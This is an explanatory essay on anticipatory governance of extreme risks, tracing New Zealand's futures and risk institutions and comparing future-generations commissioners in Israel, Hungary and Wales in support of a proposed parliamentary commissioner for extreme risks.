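# Anticipatory governance of extreme risks and the proposal for a parliamentary commissioner

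## What extreme risks are and what anticipatory governance means

Anticipatory governance of extreme risks is a government's work to find, weigh and reduce dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or wreck civilisation, before they happen. Governments routinely plan for floods, earthquakes and influenza. Boyd and Wilson (2021) noted in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* that governments rarely plan for anything much worse. For example, diplomats pursue nuclear disarmament, but hardly anyone prepares for nuclear winter, the cold and dark that could follow if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun.

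Matt Boyd is a New Zealand researcher on catastrophic risk, and Nick Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago. They ended their article by proposing that New Zealand appoint an independent commissioner for extreme risks, who would answer to Parliament rather than to ministers. The case for a commissioner rests on the claim that ministers and departments, left to themselves, will neglect these risks.

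### The risks

"Extreme risk" is an umbrella term for global catastrophic and existential risks. Boyd and Wilson use "global catastrophic risk" to mean a risk that could kill at least a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, or do trillions of dollars of damage. The financial threshold is far easier to meet. Covid-19 killed well under one per cent of the world's population but cost trillions, so on a literal reading it qualified. An existential risk is a global catastrophic risk that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential, for example by leaving survivors in endless ruin or tyranny. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition is the starting point for *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024).

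Boyd and Wilson list more than a dozen extreme risks. They include nuclear war and the winter that would follow it, and very large volcanic eruptions, which could dim the sun in much the same way. Pandemics are listed both as natural events and as the result of people building or altering a pathogen and releasing it, by accident or on purpose. The list also includes solar storms, which are bursts of material from the sun that disturb the Earth's magnetic field and can disable satellites and power grids. Another risk is uncontrolled artificial intelligence, meaning a system more capable than people, with goals that diverge from theirs. The remaining entries include asteroids, climate change, ecosystem collapse and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Boyd and Wilson hold that the human-made dangers probably account for most of the total risk. This is a judgement,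 since there is no record of extinctions to count. It matters in practice because people can change the odds of a war or a laboratory leak, but not of an eruption.

They can change what an eruption does, though. Liu and colleagues write risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. In a solar storm, the storm is the hazard, a power grid with no spare transformers is the vulnerability, and the share of daily life that depends on the grid is the exposure. Vulnerability and exposure have no units, so the formula can guide thinking about risk but can't be used to calculate it. It still shows how a small country can reduce its risk from a war it can't prevent, by reducing its vulnerability and exposure. It also explains the "boring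 apocalypses" of the title, in which slow institutional failures cause the damage and no single event is fatal.

### From first warning to review

*Anticipatory Governance* (Boston, 2016) gives the fullest description of the practice. Jonathan Boston, a professor of public policy in Wellington, presents it as an ideal and concedes that most governments fall short of it. Under this ideal, officials regularly scan for signs of trouble, including signs that fall outside every department's plans. They assess each danger using scenarios and stress tests of existing rules, then set priorities. They act, preferring prevention to cure, and later review what they did against new evidence and adjust it.

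*Anticipatory Governance* (2026), from the McGuinness Institute, a Wellington think tank, presents these steps as a timeline with two tracks. The first starts at a weak signal and moves through exploration and an agreed strategy to action and repeated review. The second starts later, and the issue reaches the headlines while ministers scramble, risks combine and the usual measures fail. The institute advocates anticipatory governance, and its timeline has no branch for weak signals that turn out to be nothing, though a real scanning team would meet many of them. Two of its prompts are still useful: whether there is a protocol for the danger, and whether an institution is responsible for it. Boyd and Wilson argue that nobody is responsible for many of the threats that cut across departments.

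Disaster response begins when the event does and relies on experience of earlier events. New Zealand's emergency planners divide their work into reduction, readiness, response and recovery. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), which coordinates national risk work, keeps this scheme in its *National Resilience System Handbook* (2026). Anticipatory governance lies mostly in reduction and readiness. In a Cabinet paper that DPMC (2025) released, the minister wanted a sound emergency management system and also wanted agencies "to get ahead of crises before they hit us".

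Covid-19 shows how the sequence can fail partway through. Experts had identified the risk after the SARS outbreak, when they called coronaviruses a time bomb. But New Zealand's pandemic plan dealt with influenza, and Boyd and Wilson report that decision makers had not considered border closure and managed quarantine, the measures that later proved most effective. They call the pandemic a "black elephant", meaning a catastrophe that experts widely predict and everyone else ignores. This kind of account benefits a little from hindsight, because experts also predict catastrophes that do not happen. A government therefore needs a way to rank the warnings.

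One common yardstick is expected annual loss, the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would cost New Zealand NZ$400 billion, about ten times Boston's figure for the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010–11. Then

0.001 × NZ$400 billion = NZ$400 million a year.

On this measure, the catastrophe is equivalent to floods that cost NZ$400 million every year. A programme that halved its probability would be worth up to NZ$200 million a year. Boyd and Wilson would rank risks by the amount of expected harm that action could prevent, so an unstoppable asteroid would rank low however large it is. The method requires a probability, but many extreme risks involve deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes.

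### Why elected governments may do too little

New Zealand elects a parliament every three years. The catastrophe in the example has about a 0.3% chance of happening within one term, so a government that spends nothing on it saves money and has a 99.7% chance of finishing the term without it happening. Political scientists call governments' tendency to favour near-term interests over long-term ones "presentist bias". Boston attributes it not only to impatient voters but also to the timing of prevention, because the costs fall now and the benefits come years later, perhaps under another party. Governments also cannot bind their successors, so a minister who expects the next government to cancel a programme has less reason to begin it. Boston was writing mainly about creeping problems such as ageing populations and emptying aquifers, which get visibly worse, unlike a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

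Reducing the risk of global catastrophe is also difficult because it is a nearly pure public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they paid for it. New Zealand has roughly five million of the world's eight billion people. If its government paid for research that made an engineered pandemic less likely, more than 99.9% of the people protected would live elsewhere, and future generations, who have no vote, would also benefit. Each country therefore does better by waiting for another to pay. This argument applies less well to resilience than to prevention. Food stores and backup communications in New Zealand would mostly serve New Zealanders, so their neglect needs another explanation.

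Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, supplies one under the name "the tragedy of the uncommons". In the familiar tragedy of the commons, fishers with a shared stock each gain by taking more until the stock collapses. Societies can escape it, because people see the catch fall and learn to cooperate. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that rare catastrophes offer no such lesson. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, had already set out how the neglect comes about:

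- People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and for an event that has never happened there is no example, so no public alarm pushes politicians to act.
- Concern does not grow in step with the number of deaths. Very large numbers leave people numb.
- Preventing something that probably would not have happened this decade brings little financial or political reward.
- The threat of punishment is weak, because those who create the danger may expect a bailout, or the catastrophe may wipe out the institutions involved.

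The result reverses a well-known pattern in which the public worries more than experts do about unusual but vivid dangers such as terrorism. Experts worry more about ultra-rare catastrophes. Wiener draws from this a more specific case for precaution than the usual appeal to uncertainty. Governments handle many uncertain policies by trying something and correcting it, but they can't do this after an unrecoverable catastrophe.

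Wiener is wary of trying to guard against everything. The less likely the events considered, the more scenarios one can imagine, and a precaution against one catastrophe may make another more likely. He recommends expert analysis and strong oversight bodies at the centre of government. His American example, the White House office that reviews regulations, is part of the executive, so one can accept his whole diagnosis without wanting a parliamentary commissioner.

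The way governments divide their work adds to the neglect. Boyd and Wilson argue that officials in each department are busy with daily operations and regard their own risks as the important ones, so nobody compares dangers across the whole set. In New Zealand, DPMC assigns each of the 28 entries in the national risk register, the government's list of major risks, to one or more coordinating agencies. Space weather belongs to the business ministry, disease outbreaks to the health ministry, and volcanic activity to a ministry that also looks after cities and transport. DPMC itself handles the misuse of artificial intelligence and biotechnology. The separation is not complete, because boards of chief executives oversee these agencies and coordinate their work. However, the volcanic entry describes ash, lava, mudflows and gas, while a distant eruption that cut sunlight for a year would affect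 farming, trade and fuel at once.

Most of this is inferred from incentives, but there is some direct evidence. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people working on the governance of artificial intelligence or biotechnology, including civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. The interviewees widely doubted that existing arrangements would cope, and several described governance as reactive. One, speaking in late 2019, feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened. But they did not attribute everything to political incentives. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, and Nathan and Hyams concluded that the subject is often neglected almost by accident.

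With sixteen interviewees, found largely through personal contacts, the study cannot show how common either problem is, and it did not cover New Zealand's government. The distinction still matters a good deal for the proposal, because an office devoted solely to extreme risks could plausibly help if the problem is overstretched attention, but if the problem is incentives, ministers may read its reports and carry on as before. Some interviewees distrusted new institutions altogether. One who led United Nations policy on health security said that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work."

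### Who does what in New Zealand

Ministers, led by the prime minister, decide policy, and senior ministers do so together in Cabinet. Departments, each under a politically neutral chief executive, advise ministers and carry out their decisions. DPMC leads the work on national risks across departments, and the National Emergency Management Agency runs the emergency system. Parliament makes the laws and holds ministers to account, partly through select committees, which are groups of members who examine bills, spending and policy and can hold inquiries.

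Ministers can change quickly. The ruling coalition fell just short of a majority in the final count of the November 2026 election, according to CNA's *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls just short of majority* (2026). In early December, five ministers were about to leave office and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon was to act as finance minister, according to 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026).

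A department works directly under its ministers, while an arm's-length agency, or Crown entity, is a separate legal body. The Public Service Commission's official guide, *Te whakamahere i te rāngai tūmatanui Mapping the public sector*, distinguishes three types of Crown entity by how far ministers can direct them. Ministers can direct a Crown agent to give effect to government policy, but they can only tell an autonomous Crown entity to have regard to it. An independent Crown entity takes policy directions only where its own legislation allows them. All three belong to the executive branch, and Boyd and Wilson warn that a new government can ignore or abolish an arm's-length agency.

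An officer of Parliament is independent of the executive. New Zealand has three such officers: the Ombudsman, who handles complaints against government bodies; the Controller and Auditor-General, who checks public spending; and the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment. They have considerable powers to investigate and are accountable to Parliament. Andrew Beattie, then a senior official in the Office of the Clerk of the House, described how their independence works in practice in *Officers of Parliament* (2006). A committee open to every party and chaired by the Speaker seeks unanimous agreement on a candidate. The House then recommends that person to the governor-general, who makes the appointment. The same committee considers the officers' budget bids, with comment from the Treasury, and recommends the amounts to the House. A minister embarrassed by the Auditor-General therefore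 cannot directly cut the office's funds in response.

Parliament can still abolish an officer of Parliament's post. It created a privacy commissioner for the Wanganui Computer Centre as an officer of Parliament in 1976 and abolished the post in 1993. Officers of Parliament also cannot give ministers orders, and Boyd and Wilson concede that governments sometimes seem to ignore the environment commissioner's advice.

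Parliament also grants the status sparingly. In 1989 its Finance and Expenditure Committee set five criteria, which the government endorsed. An officer must exist only as a check on the executive's arbitrary use of power, and must do only what the House itself could do. Parliament should create such offices rarely, give each its own legislation, and periodically review whether each still deserves the status. The Ombudsman and the environment commissioner predate these rules, and the Auditor-General, who gained the formal status in 2001, had existed for far longer. A commissioner for extreme risks would be the first wholly new office to meet these criteria, and its supporters would have to persuade Parliament that searching for distant catastrophes counts as a check on executive power.

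## New Zealand from 1976 to 2020: a futures commission, an environment commissioner and a secret risk register

### The Commission for the Future

In 1976 a task force on economic and social planning published *New Zealand at the Turning Point*. Its recommendations led to two new public bodies, the New Zealand Planning Council and the Commission for the Future, according to the McGuinness Institute's *Revisiting Tomorrow*. The commission's job was to consider opportunities, trends and risks up to thirty years away. *How New Zealand Led The World in Futuring* (2021) dates the commission's first minuted meeting to September 1976. Parliament gave it a legal basis in the New Zealand Planning Act 1977.

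*A Commission for the Future* (Dale, 2021) sets out the commission's duties under that Act. The commission had to study the country's long-term economic and social possibilities, with particular attention to science and technology. It formally reported to the executive, through a minister, but it also had to inform members of Parliament, publish its findings and promote discussion of them.

The futures commission studied catastrophe among other subjects. In March 1982 it produced *Nuclear Disaster*, a report on how nuclear war could start, the devastation of the northern hemisphere and the effects on the global environment. Further chapters covered medical, socioeconomic and strategic crises in New Zealand, and the report ended with a fictional account called "Apocalypse 1989".

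By then the commission was nearly finished. In 1981 *Shortcomings in planning N.Z.'s future*, by the journalist Oliver Riddell, had called it the most obvious candidate for scrapping among the planning agencies. In April 1982 both its directors were about to leave, and The Press pointed out in *Commission will continue to function* (1982) that only an act of Parliament could abolish a statutory body. The commission last met in May. In September Parliament passed the New Zealand Planning Act 1982, which rewrote the planning law and kept the Planning Council.

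The McGuinness Institute calls the commission's closure under Robert Muldoon's government controversial. Dale records the closure without giving a reason. The commission's directors had gone and its meetings had stopped well before Parliament changed the law, so in its last months the statute preserved only its legal existence. Its former chairperson set up a private successor, the New Zealand Futures Trust, which did research and produced a journal until 2012.

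### A nuclear war seen from a distance

The Planning Council took up the nuclear question four years later. In August 1986 Prime Minister David Lange announced a six-month study of how a major war in the northern hemisphere would affect New Zealand's environment, economy and society. The government would pay for it with $125,000 of compensation money, according to *Compensation linked to 'nuclear winter' study*. Lange said that at best the study would show that New Zealanders could survive, and at worst that they would die too, but with more notice. He offered another $500,000 if the study found a feasible way to survive a nuclear winter.

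Wren Green, who led the three-person team, describes its method in *Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries* (Green, 2024). The team did little original research. It wrote a scenario and put it to people who ran or knew each part of the economy, and more than 300 individuals and organisations responded. They described the immediate crises they would face, their first priorities, the problems they expected after six months, and what they could usefully do beforehand. The team also interviewed heads of government departments.

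In the scenario, the war destroyed some military bases and communications sites in Australia, but no bomb fell on New Zealand. All trade with the northern hemisphere stopped for the foreseeable future. New Zealand had made few preparations. The team also considered a high-altitude explosion whose electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics, would cover the whole country.

The results differed sharply from what the public feared. In a national survey for the study, 46% of respondents named radioactive fallout as the most serious consequence and only 4% named the loss of trade. By Green's figures, about 13% of the fallout from a war rises high enough to circle the globe, and about 2% of that would reach New Zealand:

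0.13 × 0.02 = 0.0026, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of all the fallout.

Scientists expected the extra cancers to be undetectable over 70 years. If three megatons of nuclear weapons had exploded on Australia, radioactive iodine might have caused about 650 fatal cancers in New Zealand over the following decades, though prompt precautions would have reduced that number. Losing imported insulin would have killed more than 6,000 people with severe diabetes within a year.

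Colder weather would slow pasture growth and could destroy crops such as potatoes and maize, but New Zealand exported so much food that the cold alone was very unlikely to cause starvation. The greater danger was that farms, food factories and trucks would run out of diesel. The team roughly estimated that losing northern markets could immediately cut employment by 40–50%. Most medicines would last three to six months at normal rates of use, or up to two years under strict rationing. If the electromagnetic pulse struck as well, experts thought engineers could restore perhaps a quarter of the electricity network within ten days, and at most half after a year.

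Risk combines hazard, vulnerability and exposure. New Zealand could do almost nothing about the hazard, and most of the harm came from its dependence on imports. A government can reduce that dependence in peacetime, and the same preparations would help in a pandemic or a financial collapse. The numbers are expert guesses about a single scenario that is harsh for trade. The team was much less sure how people would behave. Some contributors doubted that officials worried about their own families would make good decisions, others expected the government to assume draconian powers, and optimists hoped for cooperation between the government and local communities. Green thinks these intangibles would probably matter more than the physical losses.

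The team recommended better public information, contingency plans and efforts to prevent nuclear war. It also wanted a publicity and planning unit, and The Auckland Sun's *Let's plan now for the worst* (1987) urged the government to set one up immediately. By December more than 100 submissions had come in. The Press reported in *Last say on nuke impact* (1987) that most seemed to agree with the findings, and that an interdepartmental group would use them in a report to the government. The total eventually reached 219, according to a thesis on the study, *New Zealand after nuclear war* (1988).

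Parliament dissolved the council on 1 December 1991 under the New Zealand Planning Council Dissolution Act 1991. Green returned to the subject in a discussion paper, *Nuclear War: Are we prepared?* (2022), and by 2024 he judged that New Zealand was more vulnerable than in 1987 and apparently lacked plans for rationing essential goods if trade stopped. The country did have a National Fuel Plan, dating from 2020, but Green objected that it assumed any supply crisis would pass within months and did not work out how much fuel critical services would need.

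### The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment

One office from this period, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, did survive. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed New Zealand's environmental policies and recommended stronger environmental advice to government and a separate body for audit and oversight, according to the office's *The Commissioner*. Parliament created the office through the Environment Act 1986, and it opened in January 1987. The minister responsible called it "a bold and unique innovation" (quoted in Sharma's *A productive anomaly*, 2010). Boyd and Wilson modelled their own proposal on it.

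The governor-general appoints the commissioner for five years on the recommendation of the House of Representatives, which can recommend the same person again. When a term expires, the commissioner normally stays until the House has settled on a reappointment or a successor, so a government cannot leave the office vacant just by letting a term run out. The governor-general can permanently remove a commissioner only at the formal request of the House, and only for incapacity, bankruptcy, neglect of duty or misconduct. An outside authority sets the salary, and nobody may reduce it during the appointment. The commissioner cannot also be a member of Parliament or of a local authority.

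The commissioner decides most of what to work on. He or she may review the system of agencies that manage natural resources, examine how well public authorities carry out environmental planning, and investigate anything that may have harmed the environment or could harm it. A select committee can request a report on a bill or petition, and the House can direct the commissioner to hold an inquiry with the powers of a formal commission of inquiry. Because the Act covers natural as well as human causes, and counts people and communities as part of the environment, a commissioner could arguably already investigate the effects of a huge eruption or a nuclear winter.

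During an investigation, the commissioner can require anyone to provide information or documents, and can summon witnesses and question them under oath. Someone who refuses without a lawful excuse faces a fine of up to $1,000. The law makes an exception for people bound to secrecy by other laws, although public servants can't cite the Public Service Act or the Official Information Act as a reason to refuse. A commissioner for extreme risks with the same powers might run into that exception more often, for example when asking about intelligence on weapons or engineered pathogens.

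The commissioner can make recommendations but cannot require anyone to carry them out, as the office states in *Functions and powers* (2024). The government doesn't have to reply to them either. Lesley Ferguson, then a parliamentary official, described a partial remedy in *Parliament's Watchdogs* (2010). Before October 2008, a select committee had to open an inquiry to examine one of the commissioner's reports, and committees did so infrequently. Since then, each report has gone automatically to a committee. If the committee makes its own recommendations to the government, the government must respond publicly, though it can reject them.

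The office is small for its wide remit. Its funding for 2025/26 was just under NZ$5 million, including NZ$4.496 million for reports and advice and NZ$406,000 for the commissioner's remuneration, according to the New Zealand Treasury's *Vote Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment* (2025). Its small team has backgrounds ranging from soil science and law to risk analysis.

Simon Upton, a former environment minister, has been commissioner since October 2017. His July 2025 *Submission on National Policy Statement for Natural Hazards* (2025) supported the government's plan for a national policy on natural hazards but called the draft the "bare bones" of what councils would need. The draft did not make clear how councils should handle uncertainty, gave no guidance on including climate risk, and left out infrastructure. A few months later, in the office's *Annual report for the year ended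 30 June 2025* (2025), he passed on complaints from rural communities about New Zealand's "lurching, stop-start approach" to policy.

It is hard to say how often governments follow such advice. Boyd and Wilson concede that governments sometimes seem to ignore it, but give no example. Counting accepted recommendations would not settle the question, because a minister might have acted anyway, or might adopt an idea years later without crediting its source.

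The office's durability is easier to judge, since it has outlived the Commission for the Future, the Planning Council and the Ministry for the Environment. The 1986 Act provided for both the ministry and the commissioner. Parliament abolished the ministry on 1 July 2026 and moved its work into a larger one, but left the commissioner in place. The ministry is only one comparison, though, and it lasted almost forty years.

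### Why Parliament has so few officers

Any proposal for a similar office had to meet the 1989 criteria, which confine officers of Parliament to checking the executive on the House's behalf. Ministers who want a new officer should consult the Officers of Parliament Committee before Cabinet approves the drafting of a bill, but no rule requires it.

Most proposals for new officers of Parliament have failed. Beattie mentions attempts to give similar standing to ombudsmen for the insurance, banking and electricity industries, none of whom became officers. Ferguson lists calls to make the Human Rights Commissioner, the Children's Commissioner, the Commerce Commission and the police complaints authority officers of Parliament, but Parliament took up none of these calls.

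Two of the refusals are especially relevant to an office that would warn about catastrophes. In 2000 a select committee considered a parliamentary commissioner for children and decided that an officer of Parliament could not be an advocate, because advocacy would conflict with the duty to be impartial. In 2004 a review of the Retirement Commissioner's status concluded that the officer-of-Parliament model was also wrong for the work of informing or educating people. *Evidence session nine* (2025), a briefing by SPICe, the Scottish Parliament's research service, describes both decisions.

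The environment commissioner would struggle to meet these criteria. Under the 1986 Act, the commissioner must spread information about the environment and encourage preventive measures, duties that seem similar to education and advocacy. But the office was created before the criteria, so its existence alone does not justify creating another commissioner on the same lines.

Robert Buchanan, a lawyer whose research Ferguson discusses, thinks the need for independence alone is a poor reason to make a body an officer of Parliament. Courts and many agencies scrutinise governments without belonging to Parliament, and since 2004 New Zealand has had independent Crown entities for work that needs protection from ministerial direction. However, these entities get their public funding through a government department, so ministers control the amount, whereas the House approves the budgets of its own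 officers. Buchanan suggests that independent Crown entities might seek to become officers of Parliament for this reason. Ferguson replies that this would not fit the 1989 criteria, because the House sets its officers' budgets only on the ground that they do work it could do itself.

The most recent serious attempt before 2021 came in 2019, when Cabinet proposed a parliamentary budget officer to monitor the government's fiscal strategy and estimate the cost of political parties' election policies. Finance Minister Grant Robertson said that making the role an officer of Parliament would give it the necessary independence, according to Scoop's *Independent election policy costing unit a step closer*. Almost everyone who responded to the Treasury's consultation welcomed the idea.

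The opposition National Party did not support the plan for a fiscal watchdog, and its leader, Simon Bridges, accused the government of trying to gain an unfair advantage over his party. Newsroom's *Plans for fiscal watchdog stay on ice* reported that the plan then went on hold because creating a new officer of Parliament required unanimous agreement. The clerk of the House also objected on principle, arguing that costing party policies would not involve checking executive power on the House's behalf. The Speaker also opposed giving that job to an officer of Parliament.

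In *Reviving the Proposal For a Parliamentary Budget Officer*, Ball, Irwin and Scott (2024) agreed with the clerk about election policies but thought the rest of the job fitted the criteria well. They wanted an officer who would assess whether the government was following its own fiscal rules and help Parliament examine the government's forecasts. National's deputy leader had already called for the plan's revival before she became finance minister. According to the NZ Herald, a later bill from Barbara Edmonds, a member of Parliament, would let the officer propose subjects for inquiry each year, subject to the House's agreement.

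The episode is an awkward precedent for a commissioner for extreme risks. Opposition from one large party was enough to stop the budget officer, even though the proposal had a familiar subject, an obvious connection with Parliament's control of spending and broad support outside Parliament. But much of the dispute was about election policies, and no party has such an obvious reason to object to an estimate of the probability of a volcanic winter.

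Some other parliaments have granted the status more freely. Scotland had seven parliamentary officials by the time Ferguson wrote, including a commissioner for children and young people. In October 2024 its parliament agreed to a moratorium on new ones while a committee reviewed the arrangement, and that committee took evidence on New Zealand's model. So there is a practical case for granting the status sparingly, even if New Zealand's restraint has kept out some good candidates.

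### The Children's Commissioner

The Children's Commissioner failed to become an officer of Parliament and remained in the executive branch as an independent Crown entity. Ministers could not direct its findings, but its legal framework proved less settled than that of the environment commissioner, who is an officer of Parliament.

In 2022 Parliament passed a law to replace the Children's Commissioner Act 2003, with effect no later than July 2023. After the government changed in 2023, Parliament amended the new law as part of a wider act on the oversight of Oranga Tamariki, the child protection agency. The law has been called the Children's Commissioner Act 2022 since 1 August 2025.

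A government may have good reasons to reorganise an office, so frequent revision doesn't prove interference. Legal status doesn't fully explain the difference either, because Parliament could rewrite the Environment Act by the same ordinary majority. An officer of Parliament also has a budget that ministers don't control and a custom of agreement between parties, and both make changes politically harder. For a commissioner concerned mainly with events that might not occur for a century, two reorganisations in three years could use up much of the time available for any long project.

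### Risk work inside government up to 2021

While these offices came and went, the executive developed its own way of assessing national risks. Boyd and Wilson trace its recent history from a 2017 report by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. Security agencies, local councils and scientific bodies had usually assessed dangers separately. Officials then introduced a national process with a common method, but it concentrated on natural threats and operational risks to government bodies.

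In 2018 the Treasury published a discussion paper on protecting the country's human, social, natural and financial or physical capital, meaning the skills, relationships, resources and assets on which well-being depends. The paper recommended better institutions for reducing risk, including changes to legislation and governance. It also called for government, business and civil society to work together on resilience.

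The National Disaster Resilience Strategy came next, in 2019. According to Boyd and Wilson, it focused heavily on earthquakes, tsunamis and other natural hazards and did not mention global catastrophic or existential risks. They found the same gap in the Sendai Framework, the international disaster risk agreement that the strategy followed. If human-made dangers account for most of the extreme risk, as Boyd and Wilson believe, the strategy left out most of it.

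Scientific advice from outside the main departments was also fragile. The Office of the Chief Science Advisor began a series of reports called *Understanding Risk*, which stopped after the adviser, Peter Gluckman, finished his term and the government changed. Boyd and Wilson also cite the Public Health Advisory Committee, which they say became impotent under a government that did not support it. They were arguing for a new office and describe both cases only briefly, but the cases fit the earlier history of the Commission for the Future.

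A team in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet spent several years building a national risk register. It reportedly covered the worst credible version of each danger and contained 42 risks in five groups: natural hazards, biological hazards, technological hazards, malicious threats and economic crises. The government kept the register secret, so Boyd and Wilson could not confirm the number of risks, check whether nuclear winter was among them, or see how officials had estimated the probabilities.

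After the Christchurch mosque attacks of 2019, officials released part of a summary of the risk register's terrorism entry in response to a journalist's request under the Official Information Act. The summary listed the threat as "very high", but officials made that assessment after the attacks, and their earlier rating remained unclear. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the register had given a useful warning.

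Boyd and Wilson accepted that publishing the full register could reveal weaknesses to an attacker or damage relations with another country. They thought the government should remove those details and publish the rest, because outside experts could then correct mistakes and the government would find it harder to ignore a danger it had publicly acknowledged. DPMC had not published a list of national risks in 2021, but it has since done so.

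Gluckman had by then joined the critics. In *Uncertain but Inevitable*, a 2021 report, he and Anne Bardsley called for more openness and for external review of the register. They wanted the Auditor-General, who already reported to Parliament, to oversee the work, and did not ask for a new office.

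## Commissioners and committees for future generations in other countries

Israel, Hungary and Wales each created a commissioner with a broader role than New Zealand's environment commissioner, to defend the interests of future generations, who cannot yet vote. Israel's office closed after one term, and Hungary's became a deputy's post inside a larger office. The Welsh office still exists after ten years, but the law gives it little power. None of the three focused mainly on extreme risks, but they are the closest precedents for the office that Boyd and Wilson proposed.

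### Israel's commission, 2001–2006

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, established a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), he could examine any bill that might harm future generations, as well as secondary legislation (the detailed rules made under an act). He could give his opinion while a committee was discussing a bill, or attach it to the bill itself, and he had extensive rights to information. He could work on any subject on the Knesset's agenda, and chose those where he expected to have the most effect, including education, health, the environment, the budget and science.

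Shoham's most significant power as commissioner was the right to enough time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in a busy legislature comes close to a right to delay it. A government that needs to pass a bill before the summer recess has to bargain with anyone who can hold it up for three weeks. Shoham later wrote that delaying a bill risked antagonising every side. He used the power rarely, and then only informally and behind the scenes.

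Knesset members turned against the commission anyway. Teschner, writing for the Knesset's research centre, attributed this to its cost and to a feeling among members that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that the commission had failed to separate supplying facts from making moral judgements, and that an outsider was taking over the members' role. The commission closed in 2006.

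Shoham was defending his own record and Teschner worked for the institution that closed the office, so neither was neutral. But they agree that the commissioner lost support over a power he hardly ever used, presumably because members had to allow for it whenever they planned a bill. Being attached to parliament may have protected him from ministers, but it left him exposed to the members, who lost patience with him before ministers did.

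The complaint about morality also deserves some weight. Deciding how much today's taxpayers should give up for people living in 2100 depends partly on values, and not only on evidence about matters such as how many people a drought would affect. Elected members can reasonably think that they should make that decision.

### Hungary's commissioner, 2008–2011

In November 2007, six years after a failed attempt, all five parties in Hungary's parliament agreed to create a commissioner for future generations, and the vote was almost unanimous, according to the commissioner's *Annual Report 2009*. Parliament created the post by amending the law on the existing civil rights commissioner, so the new official joined a group of four ombudsmen, each with a separate office. President László Sólyom nominated Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, and parliament elected him on 26 May 2008 for six years.

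The idea came largely from a campaign group, Védegylet (Protect the Future), and Sólyom strongly backed it. By December 2008 Fülöp had a full office of about 40 people, according to a poster from Converge, a European research project. An ombudsman's office mostly investigates and reports on complaints, such as those about a factory or a planned road. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, an article prompted by Fülöp's first annual report, described his powers as "strong and very specific".

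Hungary's separate office for future generations lasted less than four years. On 1 January 2012, a new law merged the ombudsmen's offices under a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The specialist ombudsmen became deputies, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman* by the merged office (AJBH). Fülöp left in August 2012, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016). His original term had 21 months left.

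Much of the work continued. The commissioner and the deputy can comment on draft laws that affect future generations and on other plans that would affect their quality of life. People who think a public body is infringing fundamental rights can petition them, and a case can lead to the Constitutional Court reviewing the law itself, as the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development explains. Parliament still elects the deputy by a two-thirds majority. In February 2017 it chose Gyula Bándi, another environmental lawyer, by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*.

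The president had nominated Fülöp, but the general ombudsman nominated Bándi. A deputy therefore needs the confidence of a superior as well as that of parliament, and a superior who wants to avoid conflict can nominate someone who also wants to avoid it. The post still seems to have some value. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, credits the Hungarian model with an outstanding role at home and internationally.

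The merger is weak evidence of what members thought of the future generations office in particular, because the other specialist ombudsmen lost their independence at the same time. It is better evidence that cross-party support may not last, since near-unanimity in 2007 did not protect the office from a different parliament four years later. A New Zealand commissioner would also start with agreement between the parties, which custom requires, but could face a different parliament after each three-yearly election.

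The subjects remained mostly environmental. At his parliamentary hearing, Bándi emphasised animal protection, air pollution, soil protection and energy efficiency. These are long-term problems, but a country could solve them all without having a plan for nuclear winter.

### Wales: duties for many bodies, few powers for the commissioner

The Welsh commissioner is one part of a much larger scheme under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, most of which came into force in April 2016. Andrew Minnis of the Welsh parliament's research service describes how the scheme works in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026). Fifty-five public bodies, from the Welsh ministers and the health boards to the National Library, must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, including a healthier, a more equal and a more resilient Wales. Each body must publish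 the steps it will take and how it will fund them, and report on its progress every year. It must also take account of five "ways of working", two of which, long-term thinking and prevention, come close to anticipatory governance.

Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years, after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker took over in March 2023. The commissioner advises public bodies, monitors progress towards their objectives, carries out research and publishes a report in the year before each Senedd election.

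The commissioner's strongest power comes from section 20 of the Act, which allows the commissioner to review how a public body is applying the Act. The body must take part, provide evidence and respond to the recommendations. Minnis writes that public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations. But Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's inquiry into the Act's first ten years that public bodies don't have to carry out what he recommends, so "it's not a strong power" (*Fit for the Future?*, 2026).

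Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, sorts Welsh commissioners into three types. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can enforce legal standards. Champions, such as the Children's Commissioner, defend the rights of a particular group. Promoters, such as the future generations commissioner, only encourage and advise.

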